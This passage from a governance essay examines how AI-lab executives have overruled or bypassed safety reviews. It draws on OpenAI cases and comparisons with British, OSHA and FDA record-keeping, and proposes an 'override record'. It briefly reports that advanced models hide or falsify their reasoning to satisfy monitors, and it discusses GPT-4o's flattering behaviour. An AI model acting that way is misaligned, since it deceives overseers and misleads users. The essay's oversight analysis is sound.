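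The user data was also weaker evidence than it looked. Engineers had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI uses the same kind of rating to judge its A/B tests. If training on approval had made the model more flattering, the flattery would probably raise its score in a test that measured approval. The designers were judging the model by a different standard, so their doubts deserved more weight than their number suggested.

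The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest miss was letting its automated evaluations and A/B tests "overrule those vibe checks". That describes the outcome well, but it is less clear that anyone overruled a recommendation. The designers reported a feeling, and OpenAI does not describe any of them as asking for a delay. Their job was to judge whether the model behaved as the company intended, which overlaps with safety work but is not the same. This is therefore a borderline override, much like the case of Rockwell's unclear warning about ice before the Challenger launch.

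OpenAI doesn't identify who decided to approve the launch. Its account uses "we" throughout, gives no count of the designers who had doubts, and includes no memo from the time. A reader can't tell whether the person who approved the launch had read the designers' comments or had only heard that a few people were uneasy. The admission is candid, but an auditor could not use it as an override record.

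In the company's defense, the decision was easy to undo. By Sunday, two days after the rollout finished, staff saw that something was wrong. They changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours. An executive can reasonably accept more uncertainty about a release that takes a day to reverse than about one that could help someone build a weapon. But OpenAI acknowledged that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and a user in crisis could be harmed in the few days before a release is reversed.

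OpenAI promised to block launches over problems in areas such as deception, hallucination and personality, even if the evidence is only qualitative and "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. The first promise matters most here because it gives testers' concerns a formal standing they had lacked. OpenAI did not add a requirement to record who dismisses those concerns, or why.

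### Disputes over the Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft, its partner and investor, used to review new models through a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft said that its processes dated to 2021 and that the two companies had defined capability thresholds that triggered a review. The board reviewed these models, including GPT-4, before their first release or their use in a further product. It was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him days later.

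Several of the directors' complaints about Altman concerned what he had told people about the safety board's approvals. The evidence for these complaints varies a good deal.

#### Three features and one approval

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes an account by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter whose book about OpenAI draws on insiders' recollections. In Hagey's account, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

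Whether this was an override depends on what happened to the other two features. It was an override if the safety board had turned them down and OpenAI released them anyway, and a bypass if OpenAI released them before the safety board had considered them. If OpenAI held them back, nobody overruled anyone, and the only problem was what the directors were told. A list of approvals, kept by the safety board and open to the directors, would have let Toner check the claim in the meeting.

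Toner has criticized Altman under her own name. Fortune (2024) quoted her as saying on a podcast that he had withheld information from the directors, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. She said the directors learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had launched. Her general complaint is consistent with the story of the three features but doesn't independently confirm it.

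#### The test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India, who did not know which model they were using. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes the fullest account, a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Microsoft reportedly ran the test against the advice of its partner OpenAI and without the joint safety board's clearance.

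OpenAI's directors learned of "the breach" in India by chance. According to a New Yorker article quoted by the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI #16*, an employee took the director Tasha McCauley aside as she was leaving a meeting and asked if she knew about it. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the incident "just was kind of completely ignored".

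In May 2026, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified at the trial that the model reached users in India before the safety board had reviewed it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Campbell did not think the model was very dangerous, but she wanted a reliable process in place by the time a dangerous one came along. TechCrunch also described the India deployment as one of the red flags that led the directors to fire Altman.

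Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 in the test, the central fact in this case, but later confirmed it. Campbell's testimony supports the claim that the test came before the review. The evidence is weakest for the claim that OpenAI advised against the test, which rests on press reporting. If that claim is true, the case was an override as well as a bypass.

There was a similar dispute over Bing's wider launch. Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to take its time, because it might take the two companies a while to reduce the chatbot's inaccurate and strange answers. Unlike Thiokol, which changed its advice before the Challenger launch to the recommendation its customer wanted, OpenAI reportedly stuck to its advice, and Microsoft went ahead anyway. A file of overrides kept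 only at OpenAI could easily miss such a case, because the person who rejected the advice worked for another company.

#### The legal advice about GPT-4 Turbo

Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024. In a video deposition shown to the jury in May 2026, she said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she answered no when asked whether he had been telling the truth. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. She sent the model to the safety board anyway, to be safe.

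Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Murati was very probably talking about the same model. If so, her testimony contradicts his claim that there was no review, because she said that somebody tried to skip it and she stopped them. Her sworn statement about her own actions is better evidence than a lawyer's contention, so this case is best classed as an attempted bypass.

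Molo put his version to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour. Schizer said the directors could not accept such conduct from Altman even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming Molo's facts were true, so his answer is not evidence for them. It is still a good argument for procedural audits, because a harmless result does not excuse an executive who misleads colleagues about whether a review is necessary.

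Murati's testimony deserves considerable weight because she took part in both conversations. She now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, which is a reason for caution, but she wasn't trying to get rid of Altman in 2023. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* reported her testimony that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors to explain more fully why they fired him. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, included the episode in a memo to the directors, but he had heard about it from Murati, so the memo doesn't independently confirm her account.

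A more innocent explanation is that Altman might have taken a lawyer's qualified answer, such as "probably not, unless the model is much more capable", as a no. Murati evidently did not believe that, but her conversation with Kwon shows only that his account differed from Altman's. An email from Kwon would have been better evidence than anyone's memory. If OpenAI had required exemptions from review to come in writing from the legal department, Murati could have asked to see the document.

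Altman also testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). This is relevant to why Musk sued, especially since he owns a competitor, but not to what Kwon said about the safety board.

New directors commissioned an investigation of the firing just after Altman's return. That was the obvious time to settle these disputes, but the investigators released no report. The New Yorker, which Zvi quotes, reports that Altman said he believed every director who joined after his reinstatement had received an oral briefing. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie".

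### One week to test GPT-4o

The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 was OpenAI's first major opportunity to apply its new Preparedness Framework. The Sun Journal reported that testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. The employees expected the model to pass, but they objected to OpenAI treating its much-praised procedure as an afterthought.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned days after the launch. He wrote on X that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat". In June several current and former employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release staff from confidentiality agreements so they could warn regulators and the public about risks.

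Leike spoke under his own name, but about the company's priorities in general. Unnamed employees made the claim about the single week. This is a case of pressure on safety staff before they gave their advice, since neither complaint was a recommendation to delay the model because of something the tests had found.

A week might have been enough for a model that everyone expected to pass, but testers with less time try fewer ways of drawing out a model's abilities, so they are less likely to find a reason for delay. Anthropic extended its own evaluation deadline that year for much the same reason. An auditor reviewing the file on a rushed release would see that the tests were completed and the model passed. To notice the pressure, the auditor would also need to know how much time the testers had asked for and who had given them less.

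### Decisions about money, votes and the police

Safety staff also give advice on matters other than whether to release a model, and executives can overrule that too.

In 2023 OpenAI publicly promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its "superalignment" team, which Leike and Sutskever led. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the New Yorker that the team got 1% to 2%, and one researcher said most of that was on the oldest cluster of machines. The researchers believed OpenAI reserved better hardware for profitable work, which the company disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI dissolved the team the following year.

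OpenAI's promise is unusually well documented because the company announced it publicly. The evidence for what happened afterwards comes mostly from anonymous sources, though four people gave similar figures. The case also shows that executives do not divide neatly into careful and careless. Murati made sure a model went through safety review when she could have let the matter go, but she also turned down the head of a safety team who asked for what the company had promised.

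A smaller episode dates from February 2024, when many employees first learned from a Wall Street Journal article that Altman was planning a chip venture costing trillions of dollars. Altman told an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in". In the New Yorker's account, quoted by Zvi, Leike then wrote to Altman and asked him not to give the false impression that the teams had approved the plan. An executive can consult a safety team, ignore its answer and still say truthfully that it was consulted. Leike's message matters because he wrote it before anyone knew whether the plan would go ahead.

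Records made at the time of a decision can conflict, however. Before OpenAI adopted a profit-making structure, director Holden Karnofsky objected that the plan badly undervalued the company's nonprofit arm. Notes from the time record him voting against it. An attorney for the directors warned that his dissent "might be a flag to investigate further", and the minutes list him as abstaining, apparently without his consent. OpenAI responded that several employees recall him abstaining, and it produced the minutes. But the minutes can't settle the dispute, because their accuracy is what is disputed. Although this case concerned corporate structure rather than safety advice, it shows why objectors should keep their own dated statements.

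OpenAI also reportedly decided in 2025 not to alert the police about a user who was later linked to the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. If staff had recommended contacting the police, this was an override that did not involve a model release. It would also be especially hard to judge fairly afterwards, because warning signs look obvious once a shooting has happened. A reviewer would have to set aside their knowledge of the shooting and compare what the user had written with what other users were writing at the time, including the many who never hurt anyone. Reporting all of them would expose many innocent people to police attention.

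### Alarm over unreleased models

In November 2026, more than two dozen anonymous sources described a growing fear inside OpenAI and Anthropic that the companies' newest internal models could not be released safely (Mills 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some thought researchers could fix the problem. Others wanted the companies to keep such models for internal use, or to stop training new ones. Employees who knew what a release would involve feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

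The story is not evidence of an override at either company, because it contains no specific recommendation and its sources described a decision that executives had not yet made. It has many sources, including people at two competing companies and some who work at neither, but people who are worried are more likely to talk to a reporter than people who aren't.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when doing so was costly. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work. Anthropic's first point is fair, because a model that staff use every day can do damage without a public release.

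The report is valuable because these employees gave their warnings before anything had gone wrong. Most accounts of ignored warnings appear after a failure, when witnesses know the outcome. If either company releases one of the models, an auditor could ask whether safety staff filed these objections formally and how executives answered them.

The employees' reasons also suggest a kind of override that is harder to judge. Mills says the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. A model could then pass its safety tests while the staff who ran them no longer trusted the results. An executive who released it could cite the passing scores, and the objectors would have only their distrust of the tests. GPT-4o's designers were in much the same position in 2025, with much less at stake. An auditor would need to see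 why the executive believed the scores.

Several senators responded to the report the next day by demanding action. Mark Kelly called for safeguards and "independent examiners in these companies, now", and Bernie Sanders wanted a halt to advanced AI development (Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*).

OpenAI slowed Astra's release in August 2026 and paused some other work. Toner, a critic of Altman's management, called the pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. The head of safety systems and several other people in senior safety roles had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have followed without the pause. If he is right, safety staff had some influence over the decision even without a veto, because the company needed them to stay. A departure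 on its own is weak evidence of an override, though, since people leave jobs for many reasons.

### What the cases can show

The table grades each case by the best evidence for its main claim.

| Case | Advice or required review | Who decided | How to classify it | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 features, winter 2022 | The safety board approved one of three | Unclear; Altman reported three approvals | Approval misreported to the directors | Insiders' accounts, gathered by a named reporter |
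| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | OpenAI advised against it; the safety board had not reviewed it | Microsoft | Bypass, and probably an override | Microsoft's admission that it used GPT-4; sworn testimony that no review came first; press reports of OpenAI's advice |
| GPT-4 in Bing, 2023 | OpenAI urged Microsoft to go slowly | Microsoft | Override by a partner company | Press report |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Safety board review | Altman said it was unnecessary; Murati sent the model anyway | Attempted bypass | Sworn testimony from a participant |
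| Computing power for superalignment, 2023–24 | Leike pressed for what OpenAI had promised | Murati | Refusal of a safety team's request | OpenAI's public promise; mostly anonymous accounts of the shortfall |
| GPT-4o testing, May 2024 | Employees objected to a one-week schedule | Unclear | Pressure before a recommendation | Anonymous report |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some testers felt its behavior was off | OpenAI, without naming anyone | Borderline override | Company admission |
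| Unreleased models, November 2026 | Many employees thought release unsafe | No decision yet | Not an override | Anonymous report with more than two dozen sources |

None of these cases has produced both a written recommendation and a signed decision to reject it, which together would make an override easy to audit. Several concern whether a review took place, or what an executive told other people about it, rather than an open rejection. This suggests that a company that kept careful records of only open disagreements would miss much of what has gone wrong so far.

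The information also reached the directors haphazardly. McCauley heard about India from an employee after a meeting, and Toner herself discovered that two of the three approvals did not exist. McCauley said in her deposition that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice. Directors in that position need a source of information that doesn't depend on the chief executive.

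The table can't show how often overruling safety staff leads to harm. Suppose a company's executives overrule their safety staff 40 times, and four of those decisions cause harm. Reporters hear about three of the harmful decisions and one of the harmless ones. The public might then conclude that 75% of the overrides were wrong, when the true figure is 10%. If the company keeps its worst decisions quiet, the public could instead underestimate the rate.

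The most obvious gap in the reported cases is overrides that worked out well. Nobody sues when a model that safety staff wanted to delay does no harm, and a company has little reason to publicize that it ignored its own experts. Needless delays are missing too, because an executive who holds back a safe model on mistaken advice rarely makes the news. Without both kinds of case, readers can't tell whether executives or safety staff have better judgment.

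These cases also can't be used to rank the companies. OpenAI appears most often in the table partly because Musk sued it and because it published an account of its own mistake with GPT-4o. Under cross-examination, Campbell conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI, TechCrunch reported. A comparison based on more than opinion would require each company to record how many recommendations its safety staff made, how many its executives rejected and how those decisions turned out.

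## Writing the override record

Nobody can count or judge rejected recommendations unless the same basic facts are recorded for each one. British ministers, American chemical plants and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have kept such records for decades. In Britain, the official who objects starts the record. At a chemical plant, the company that rejects the advice must explain why. At the FDA, everyone who works on a decision adds to a single file.

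### Ministerial directions

Each British government department has an accounting officer, usually its most senior civil servant, who answers to Parliament for how the department spends its money. The officer works for a minister, who may want to spend money in a way the officer could not defend.

The Treasury's rulebook, *Managing Public Money*, sets four standards for spending. Regularity means the department has the legal power and Parliament's authority to spend the money. Propriety means proper conduct in handling it. Value for money means comparing the proposal with the alternatives, including doing nothing, and feasibility means the plan can work as intended and on time. An official checks significant proposals against these standards and takes any problem to the minister. If the minister wants to go ahead anyway, the official asks for a formal written instruction, as the government's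 collection of *Ministerial Directions* explains. Northern Ireland has a similar rule, and its Department of Finance's *Ministerial Directions* describes the "acid test" as whether the official could justify the activity if asked.

Once the minister signs the direction, the official has to carry it out, but the minister is responsible for it, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank. Senior officials therefore have a personal reason to want the disagreement in writing. Peter Riddell, then the institute's head, told Civil Service World that a direction protects the official in front of a parliamentary committee, and that "a long period of vigorous argument" comes first.

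The result is normally a pair of letters. *Local government overpayment*, for example, contains both the official's request and the minister's reply. The official also sends the papers to the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the national audit office. Since 2011 the government has published directions unless there is a reason for secrecy. If the letters are kept secret, the official must still show them to the chairs of two parliamentary committees, explain why they are confidential and estimate when they can be published, according to a Treasury answer on Parallel Parliament. An AI company could treat a record that details a dangerous capability the same way.

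In February 2015 the transport secretary directed his department to have the Pacers, cheap trains from the 1980s, withdrawn from service in northern England, although his senior official could not show that this was good value for money. It was the first direction the government had published since 2010. The Institute for Government's *One direction* concluded that it probably didn't signal a crisis of confidence between officials and ministers, since ministers give most directions for entirely legitimate reasons. A minister may care about things that a cost-benefit calculation leaves out, such as whether the north of England feels neglected.

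Ministerial directions are rare. Civil Service World's older count was 54 in two decades, or fewer than three a year. *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* (Civil Service World, 2021) reports seven in 2018, five in 2019 and 19 in 2020. Most of the 19 concerned support for businesses during the pandemic, and the government published six from the business secretary in a single month. The number rose because ministers were spending quickly in an emergency, when officials could not establish value for money in the usual way. An AI company's count of overrides could also jump for reasons unrelated to how careful its executives are.

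A low count is also easy to misread, because the number of directions understates how much influence officials have. The Institute for Government (2021) notes that ministers normally choose another option when officials warn them about a policy. An official who threatens to ask for a written direction may win the argument, in which case none is issued.

To copy this arrangement, an AI company could let the chair of its safety committee decline to endorse a release and ask the chief executive for a signed instruction. This would work only if the chair were willing to ask. British officials have a reason to ask, because if they stay quiet they may have to defend the spending to Parliament in person. The chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), whom leadership appoints, faces no such hearing and might prefer to avoid the quarrel. The company would therefore need to require a record whenever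 the decision differs from the advice, even if nobody asks for one.

British rules also define when the official must object, but leave the minister largely free to choose a reason for going ahead. The rules for American chemical plants put more pressure on the person who rejects a safety recommendation.

### Declined recommendations at chemical plants

OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, requires plants that hold large quantities of toxic, flammable or explosive chemicals to have a team study what could go wrong, such as a stuck valve or a power failure. The team needs expertise in engineering and operations, and at least one member must have worked with the process under study. The team then recommends changes.

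The regulation, eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires the employer to deal with each recommendation promptly and document how it did so. The employer must also write a schedule for any action and tell the workers affected. At a new plant, it must resolve or implement the recommendations before start-up. It must keep the hazard analysis and the documented resolutions for the life of the process, even though a team updates the analysis at least every five years.

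Resolving a recommendation does not have to mean accepting it. OSHA's enforcement directive, in force since January 2024, lets an employer decline if it has adequate evidence for at least one of these:

- The team's analysis gets important facts wrong.
- Workers at the plant, including those employed by contractors, don't need the change to stay safe and healthy.
- Another measure would protect people sufficiently.
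- The recommendation is infeasible.

The directive gives the example of a team that recommends moving two processes farther apart so that a fire in one cannot spread to the other, at a plant with no spare land. OSHA doesn't require the employer to shut down. The employer could instead install gas detectors that trigger a deluge of water, store smaller quantities of the chemicals and move non-essential staff away. It should also tell the team that it rejected or changed the recommendation, and deal quickly with anything the team proposes next. This gives the team a chance to respond, which AI labs usually don't promise their safety committees.

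These grounds are less strict in law than their wording suggests. The directive is guidance for inspectors, and for hazard analyses it only recommends that the employer put a refusal in writing. The wording is firmer for recommendations that follow an accident, which an employer can decline where it "can document, in writing and based upon adequate evidence" that one of the same four conditions is true (passage reproduced in Paradies, 2024, *OSHA PSM Guidance on Incident Investigation*).

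The list doesn't include cost or deadlines, so a manager can't openly reject a repair because it would take a month and customers are waiting. The manager may be tempted to call the repair infeasible instead, so anyone reading the file should ask what made it impossible rather than just expensive. The second ground is also too narrow for AI, because OSHA protects workers, and a chatbot that helps someone grow a pathogen threatens everyone else as well.

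A company should keep the record of why it released a model for at least as long as anybody could still run the model. The company may stop selling the model after a year but keep its weights, and a customer or thief may have a copy. If the company has published the weights, it should keep the record indefinitely.

#### The disclosure rule that has not taken effect

OSHA's rules put the reasons in the plant's files, where neighbors can't see them. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates many of the same plants to protect the public, adopted a rule that would make some of those reasons public. Plants would have to report why they declined recommendations about natural hazards, loss of power and the siting of equipment. According to the law firm Williams Mullen, plants in the most heavily regulated category would also have to explain why they rejected recommendations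 about other safety gaps.

They don't have to do so until 10 May 2028, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*. They may never have to, because in February 2026 the EPA proposed to rescind the requirement, along with many others from 2024. Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) reports that by August the public comment period had closed and the agency was expected to finish the new rule within the year.

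The EPA's general argument in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) is that the 2024 rule duplicates OSHA's and burdens plants without specific data showing that it prevents accidents. The EPA would also drop a duty to consult employees when deciding what to do about recommendations, on the grounds that people who know the process already sit on the teams that write them. The argument about data is weak for the disclosure requirement, which could hardly have prevented any accidents by 2026 because plants don't have to follow it until 2028. The argument about duplication is better, but only for record-keeping. OSHA already makes plants document their decisions, and would still do so if the EPA's proposal went through, but it doesn't make them tell the public.

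An AI company can keep complete override records without publishing them, and the records will still be useful to its board and auditors. But the duty to publish is easier to remove than the duty to keep records, because more people oppose it.

### Elevidys and the FDA's file

The FDA decides whether companies may sell a drug in the United States. Its rule on documenting decisions, 21 CFR 10.70, applies to "every significant FDA decision", according to the copy on LegalFix, a legal website. The employees who handle a matter are responsible for keeping its file complete, and the file must include the recommendations and decisions of individual employees and their supervisors. Those recommendations and decisions must "reveal significant controversies or differences of opinion and their resolution", according to the text on FindLaw.

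So a supervisor can't replace a dissenting review with a statement of consensus. An older policy from the FDA's veterinary center applies the rule to an example in which reviewers disagree about whether a drug is safe for animals. In that case, the file must contain all the written documents about the safety data, including signed reviews. An employee can also ask a supervisor to review a decision, and under a related rule published on FindLaw, the supervisor may base that review on the file. Employees may also add their own statements of disagreement.

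The most revealing use of this file concerns Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The disease destroys muscle, mostly in boys, who usually lose the ability to walk by their early teens. Peter Marks, who directed the FDA's center for biological products, first approved Elevidys in June 2023 for children aged four and five who could still walk, over his reviewers' objections. Treated boys produced a shortened version of the protein their muscles lacked. Marks thought this was reasonably likely to predict a benefit, but the reviewers did not think the company had shown that.

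A larger trial, EMBARK, then compared the treatment with a placebo in 125 boys aged four to seven. After a year, the treated boys had improved by only about 0.65 points more than the others on the main measure, a 34-point scale of movement. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time (p = 0.24), so the trial failed on the measure its designers had chosen in advance. The secondary measures looked better. For example, treated boys got up from the floor about 0.6 seconds faster than the others and covered ten meters about 0.4 seconds faster.

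The reviewers and two senior officials above them concluded that the trial's results did not support wider use. If a trial fails on its main measure and researchers then look through many others, some will look good by luck. Marks replied in a signed memo that the secondary results were persuasive when taken with the other evidence. In June 2024 he extended approval to patients aged four and over, with provisional approval for those who could no longer walk. The FDA published his memo and the opposing reviews.

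This override record is far better than anything in the reported AI cases. Readers know who made the decision, what his staff had advised and where they disagreed. They can also judge the argument for themselves, because it depends on how much weight a secondary result deserves when the main one fails, which statisticians have debated for decades. Nobody needs to reconstruct the decision from testimony, as the Rogers Commission had to after Challenger.

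In 2025 two teenagers who could not walk died of acute liver failure after receiving Elevidys. Its maker stopped supplying it to such patients in June. In July, after another patient died in a trial of a related therapy, the company briefly paused all shipments at the FDA's request. That November the FDA limited approval to patients who could walk and added its most serious type of warning, about liver failure.

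The deaths don't prove the reviewers right, because most of the argument in the memos was about whether Elevidys worked, and the deaths don't settle that. A fair substantive audit would examine what Marks knew in June 2024 about liver damage, which was already a known risk, and whether he gave it enough weight for older and heavier patients, who receive a larger dose. His memo makes that audit possible even though he left the agency in spring 2025, before the FDA reversed part of his decision.

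The provisional approval required the company to run a further trial to confirm the benefit. A record could set a similar requirement for harm, such as a new decision within a week of the first death from liver failure. Officials would then have decided, before they had a death to explain, what evidence should change their minds.

### What the record has to contain

The override record should begin with the safety staff's recommendation, quoted verbatim and signed by the staff who made it. An executive's summary is not enough, because people soften advice when they pass it on, as Rockwell's managers did with their warning about ice. If the staff changed their advice before the decision, the record should also include the earlier version. Thiokol's final fax recommended a launch, and only the version from earlier that evening would have shown NASA's senior officials that anyone had objected.

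The **decision** has to be specific enough to compare with the advice. "Proceed with additional mitigations" could describe almost any release. The entry should give the model version, who gets access and when.

The next entry is the **ground for departing** from the advice. OSHA's list is a good start, with "anyone" in place of "workers", but it omits the reason an AI executive is most likely to have, which is that waiting costs too much. An executive barred from giving that reason would probably claim a factual error instead. A better list would follow the British example and also let the executive accept the risk in return for a stated benefit. Another good reason to include this ground is that it would sometimes expose a breach of the rules at OpenAI, whose framework doesn't let executives trade the safeguards that a "High" model needs for revenue.

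The **evidence** should include what counts against the decision as well as what supports it. Otherwise an auditor can't tell whether the executive weighed an unfavorable test result or never saw it. The evidence should cover only what the executive had at the time, with later findings in separate, dated notes.

**Compensating safeguards** are the protections that the executive relies on in place of those the staff wanted. They should be working before the release, because a filter improvement promised for the end of the quarter protects no one until it is made. OSHA also expects a plant to show that a safeguard would survive the accident it is meant to guard against. For example, a backup power supply doesn't help if the fire that cuts the main power also burns through the backup's cables. Similarly, two AI filters trained on the same data can fail together, because a request worded to fool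 one may fool the other.

A **named signatory** takes responsibility for all this. The signatory should be the person who made the decision, even if someone else drafted the document. If OpenAI's chief executive delegates a decision, the designee should sign and the record should show who appointed them. At Anthropic, where the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide together, both should sign and give the **time**. Before chemical plants make a change, they have to settle its technical basis, its effect on safety and who must authorize it. Likewise, an override should take effect only after the record is signed.

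The last items in the record are the **expiry and the conditions for reversal**. Chemical plants issue permits for welding near dangerous equipment, and each permit lists the dates when the work is allowed. Before changing its process, a plant must also consider how long it will need the change. An override without an end date can easily become normal practice. An end date isn't enough by itself, though. Each of Lawrence Mulloy's waivers of the shuttle's launch constraint lasted for only one flight, but he kept issuing new ones. A renewal should therefore require new evidence and state the number of previous renewals.

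### A record filled in

The hypothetical lab with the leaky pathogen filter could fill in the form as follows. All the names and numbers are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation, verbatim | "Delay all release outside the company for 30 days, or until the filter misses no more than 2% of our dangerous test requests. It now misses 80 of 400." Safety committee, Thursday 4 March 2027, 16:10. No earlier version. |
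| Decision | Release version 1.0 to 3,000 vetted business customers on Monday 8 March at 09:00. No public release. |
| Ground for departing | Another measure gives sufficient protection. Reason for not waiting: contracts worth $40 million start on 8 March. |
| Evidence for | A second filter, which checks the model's answers, caught 70 of the 80 cases that the first filter missed. Together they miss 10 of 400, or 2.5%. |
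| Evidence against | 2.5% is above the committee's limit. With only 400 tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4% to 4.5%. Engineers tuned the second filter on some of the same requests. |
| Residual risk accepted | We expect customers to make about 200 dangerous requests a month, of which about 5 would get an answer. |
| Compensating safeguards | The second filter has been running since 5 March. If it fails, the model stops answering biology questions. Staff read every conversation about pathogens within 24 hours. |
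| Signatory and time | Ana Moreno, chief executive, Friday 5 March 2027, 17:40. |
| Expiry | 7 April 2027, 09:00. Customers lose access unless Moreno signs a new record with new test results. |
| Conditions for reversal | The head of safety closes access, without needing Moreno's approval, after 10 dangerous answers or after a single answer that an expert judges complete enough to follow. |

This record is less than a page long, and an executive who knows the case could complete it in an hour. It also makes the decision easy to criticize. Customers would get about 40 dangerous answers a month with the first filter alone (20% of 200), and about 5 with both. If Moreno had waited, they would have got none in that month. She is accepting about five dangerous answers so that the contracts can start on time, and a board member may well think this is the wrong decision.

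Moreno's ground for the override is the weakest entry in the record. She claims that the second filter gives sufficient protection, but the rate in her own evidence is 2.5%, above the committee's limit of 2%. She should either explain why the limit was too strict or admit that she is accepting extra risk for the sake of $40 million. A careful board secretary would send the record back to her before Monday.

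Because Moreno included the numbers, the conditions for reversal could also be tested before the release. If customers really do get five dangerous answers in an average month, and the answers come independently of one another, they would get ten or more by chance in only about 3% of months. A count of ten is therefore a fairly reliable sign that something is wrong. If the second filter worked only half as well on new requests as it did in the tests, as could happen if engineers had tuned it on the test set, it would catch 35 of every 80 dangerous answers that got past the first filter. Customers would then get about 22 a month, and the head of safety would reach a count of ten after about 13 days. The form has the second trigger because that is a long time to wait if one answer could be enough to start an outbreak.

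### Boilerplate, backdating and lawyers

Executives who have to give reasons soon learn to give the same ones each time. "The benefits of the release outweigh the residual risk" would fit any model, so it doesn't explain the decision. A simple test is whether the sentence could go into another record unchanged. The form above makes generic reasons harder to give by requiring the executive to answer the committee's own numbers, and an auditor can check a sample of records for repeated wording. An executive who uses the same sentence for a coding assistant and a biology model probably hasn't thought about either, but a minister who approves six similar loan schemes in a month may properly give similar reasons.

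A prefilled form can produce the same result. OSHA doesn't accept a hazard analysis in which the team leader fills in the worksheets alone and brings them to the others only for recommendations. If a staff member drafts the executive's reasons, the executive should at least have to discuss those reasons with the people who gave the advice.

#### Records written after the fact

Backdating is a greater danger, because an executive who writes the record after an accident knows which reasons will look good. The FDA's rule helps prevent this. Once an employee has dated and signed a document in the file, nobody may alter or remove it, and later corrections must go in a new document.

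An AI company can enforce this with software. When the executive signs, the system computes a hash, a short string of characters derived from the whole document, and immediately sends the hash to someone outside management, such as the board's secretary or an auditor. If anyone later changes even a comma, the document will no longer match its hash. If it still matches, the auditor can be confident that the record existed by the time the hash arrived. The company can also configure its release system to require the number of a signed record before engineers can give customers a model on which the committee's advice is still open.

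Neither measure stops an executive from deciding first and inventing reasons afterwards. They prove only that the reasons were recorded before the release, which is still valuable because the executive didn't yet know how the release would turn out.

Some decisions are too urgent to wait for a full record. If safety staff want to shut down a model during an attack, and an executive keeps it running because hospitals depend on it, two sentences and a signature should be enough at first. The executive can complete the record within a day, and the system should mark it as late. A company that uses this exception every month is using it for decisions that aren't emergencies.

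#### Copying in the lawyers

In the United States, attorney–client privilege lets a company keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court if their purpose is to get legal advice. An executive might therefore send every override record to the legal department and mark it privileged. This could keep the records from auditors and regulators as well as from the company's opponents in court, and the claim of privilege might fail. Sending a lawyer a copy of a business decision doesn't make it legal advice, and the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts.

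The company can avoid most of the problem by using two documents. The override record sets out the risk, the decision and the reasons, while the legal advice stays in a separate memo. The record then needs only to mention that the executive took legal advice, when and from whom. In the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, Mira Murati would have known from an entry like that which lawyer to ask.

#### Would the record be used in court?

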